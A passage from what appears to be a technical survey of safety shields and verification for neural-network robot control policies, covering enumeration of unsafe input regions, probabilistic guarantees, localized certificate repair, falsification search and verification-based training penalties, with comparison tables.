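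1. Divide the policy's inputs into boxes, and use random samples to sort these into safe and unsafe ones.
2. Check the apparently safe boxes with a formal verifier.
3. Group the unsafe boxes into clusters and find a compact description of each cluster.
4. At run time, call the shield only if the current input lies in one of the clusters.

The third step is necessary because there were about 60,000 unsafe boxes, and searching through all of them at every step would use up much of the time saved. A compact description may include some safe inputs, and the shield then runs unnecessarily on those. The guarantee still holds as long as the description covers every unsafe box.

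On two robot navigation tasks, the method considerably reduced the computation needed for shielding. In the task where the robot has no map, Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal check, so the guarantee is only probabilistic.

A lower average computation time doesn't help a robot with a strict deadline at each step. Suppose the shield takes 20 milliseconds, checking the clusters takes 1 millisecond, and 10% of steps need the shield. The average falls from 20 milliseconds to 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 milliseconds, but the steps that need the shield now take 21 milliseconds.

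### Listing the unsafe inputs

Ordinary verification can stop at the first unsafe input, but this method has to locate all of them. As Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, an exact answer would also give the number of unsafe inputs, and counting them is #P-hard. That makes it at least as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true, which is generally believed to be harder than finding one.

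An exact method can use branch and bound to split the input space into boxes until each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, but the number of boxes may grow exponentially. Marzari and colleagues' ε-ProVe replaces the exact check of each box with random samples. For each sampled input, it calculates a margin, such as the score of the best safe action minus the score of the forbidden one. It labels the box safe if no margin is negative and unsafe if all of them are. Otherwise it splits the box and tries again, down to a minimum size.

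The guarantee comes from applying the zero-failure formula for test runs to each box. To be 99.9% confident that at least 99.5% of a box is safe, engineers need to test 1,379 random inputs from that box and find that all are safe.

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents RF-ProVe, a newer tool that needs fewer boxes. It trains many small decision trees on 20,000 sampled inputs, takes the boxes that seem to lie entirely in the target region, and tests them with fresh samples. Without fresh samples, the error rose from 0.3% to about 3.5% on two of three control tasks. The 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately, so engineers would need 2,757 inputs per box to be equally sure about 1,000 boxes at once.

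The survey by Marzari and colleagues uses results from this work to compare four methods. The first task uses VCAS, another system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its target region is the set of all inputs for which a network gives one particular piece of advice, and its figures are averages over several networks. The second task uses the policy that steers an aircraft back into formation. Coverage is the share of the target region that a method finds, and error is the share of the method's answer that lies outside the target region.

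| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Boxes or similar pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 131 | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP (sound approximation) | 90.8% | 0% | 15 | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 122 | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 15 | 0.3 s |
| Formation | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 1,002 | 656 s |
| Formation | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 4,929 | 260 s |
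| Formation | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 136 | 66 s |

The exact method could not handle the formation network. On VCAS, the other methods were allowed to stop at 90% coverage, which explains part of their speed.

### Which errors are dangerous

The effect of these errors depends on whether the target region contains the safe inputs or the unsafe ones.

| What the boxes list | Effect of missing 9% of the target region | Effect of a 0.06% error |
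|---|---|---|
| Safe inputs | The safeguard runs where it isn't needed | The safeguard is off at some unsafe inputs |
| Unsafe inputs | The safeguard is off at 9% of unsafe inputs | The safeguard runs where it isn't needed |

Engineers should therefore list the safe inputs and run the safeguard everywhere else, including boxes that the method could not decide. With PREMAP, they can keep a hard guarantee because the list never includes an unsafe input. If they use PREMAP to list the unsafe inputs instead, they lose that guarantee. Every input on the list is unsafe, but the list may omit unsafe inputs in undecided boxes. With ε-ProVe or RF-ProVe, the guarantee is probabilistic unless a formal verifier confirms the safe boxes.

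Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, also accept treating safe areas as unsafe, but don't accept treating unsafe areas as safe. Their safeguard is always on and uses the unsafe regions to decide how far a robot must keep from obstacles. They tested it on a wheeled robot and a boat, and report no safety violations during operation.

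### How much a large safe region helps

A small error in volume can still be a large risk if the policy often visits the wrongly certified inputs. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, prove bounds that show how much this matters. Let u be the uncertified share of the input space, and ρ the share of the certified region that is actually unsafe. Let D be how many times more often the robot visits its most common inputs than it would if it visited all inputs equally. At an average step,

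chance of being in the uncertified region ≤ D × u

chance of a violation ≤ D × ρ × (1 − u)

A similar bound limits how much reward the safeguard can cost.

In one of the indoor tasks, u is 21.1% and the target for ρ is at most 0.5%. Even if the robot visited all inputs equally (D = 1), the violation bound would be about 0.4% per step, or about two violations in a run of 500 steps. With D = 100, the violation bound would be 39% per step, and the bound on time in the uncertified region would exceed 100%. The formulas are a good reason to enlarge the certified region, but they don't provide a useful guarantee for this robot.

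Corsi and colleagues designed their method for robots controlled by large models that process images and language, which are far too big for current verifiers. They split the policy into a large model, which produces a short list of numbers between −1 and 1, and a small network, which combines these numbers with readings from safety sensors to choose the action. The small network has only two layers of 32 neurons, so ε-ProVe can analyse it for every possible output of the large model. The result therefore still applies if the large model misunderstands the scene. But the method only covers rules about what the safety sensors measure, so it can't stop a robot from putting a glass too near the edge of a table.

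The table shows results from simulation. There were no violations with the shield.

| Task | Certified share of inputs | Runs with a violation, no shield | Actions replaced by the shield | Success, no shield | Success, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D world | 99.4% | 0% | 0.09% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor, pretrained model | 91.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
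| Outdoor | 82.7% | 1.6% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

The size of the certified region was a poor guide to how much the shield interfered. The pretrained indoor model had a larger certified region than the custom one, but the shield replaced about nine times as many of its actions, and its success rate fell by 12 percentage points.

On a real indoor robot, 5 of 18 runs without the shield ended in a collision, and none of the 18 runs with it did. The robot reached its goal in 11 runs either way. Eighteen runs without a collision show only that the collision rate with the shield is below about 15%, with 95% confidence.

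### Repairing a proof around a new obstacle

When a new obstacle appears, a proof about the old environment may still be valid everywhere else. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, use this to avoid verifying the whole policy again. They start with a policy and a neural barrier function that proves it safe, and draw a box around the new obstacle. Inside the box, they try three repairs in order:

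1. Keep the policy and recalculate only the last layer of the barrier function, which is a linear program.
2. Adjust the policy as well.
3. Retrain both the policy and the barrier function for the box.

They then check that the system also stays safe when it enters or leaves the box. The method worked for all five new obstacles in each of four simulated systems. Repairs took 50 seconds to 16 minutes for the first obstacle and 11 to 86 seconds for the second and third. Retraining for the whole environment usually did not finish within two hours.

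Lv and colleagues also compared their method with a shield over 200 runs. On one system with three new obstacles, the repairs took 95.7 seconds in total, while the shield took 573.2 seconds, or about 2.9 seconds per run. Repair therefore takes less total time than the shield after about 33 runs. On another system, where the shield was faster, this takes about 146 runs. Repair suits obstacles that stay in place, such as a new wall in a mine, and Lv and colleagues consider shields better suited to obstacles that soon disappear. Even for a permanent obstacle, the system has to stop or use a safeguard until the repair is finished.

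### When model checking finds no violation

A model checker can miss failures if its model is incomplete. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) builds a model from recorded runs by grouping similar states and estimating how often the policy moves from one group to another. Even if the model checker finds no violation in this model, the policy may still be unsafe, because the recorded runs may not include the dangerous situations.

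Le and colleagues therefore add a guided search for failures, known as falsification. The search starts from states with a high estimated risk, changes them to resemble situations that the recordings hardly cover, and runs the policy from there. It found 94 violations in a maze and 86 in another navigation task, while the model checker found between 5 and 11 in each environment.

With an added shield that switches to a fallback policy when a learned estimate of the risk is too high, the search found about a third fewer violations, 63 and 57. The model checker found none, so engineers who relied on it alone would have approved the policy even though the search still found dozens of violations.

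The search can also miss violations. It counts one when the learned risk estimate passes a threshold, and the shield uses the same estimate to decide when to step in, so a danger missing from the estimate is missed by both. Le and colleagues give a statistical guarantee that the method finds violations, but they assume that the risk estimate is accurate everywhere and that every unsafe run either appears in the model or starts in a state already marked as risky. The second assumption is hard to establish from incomplete recordings.

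### Using estimated violations in training

Engineers can also use estimates of unsafe regions during training, so that the finished policy needs its safeguard less often. A common safety cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, which gives the agent no information about near misses. In *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025) instead penalise the agent according to the estimated share of states in a region where its policy would act unsafely. For example, suppose a car avoids an obstacle, but its policy would choose an unsafe action in 120 of 1,000 sampled states nearby. The collision cost is 0, but the estimated violation is 12%, so the agent still receives a penalty that further training can reduce.

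Marzari and colleagues estimate the violation from samples because formal verification is too slow to repeat throughout training. In standard benchmarks and robot navigation tasks, their agents entered fewer unsafe states and performed better than agents trained with existing methods. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues had reported similar benefits from an earlier penalty of this kind in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023).
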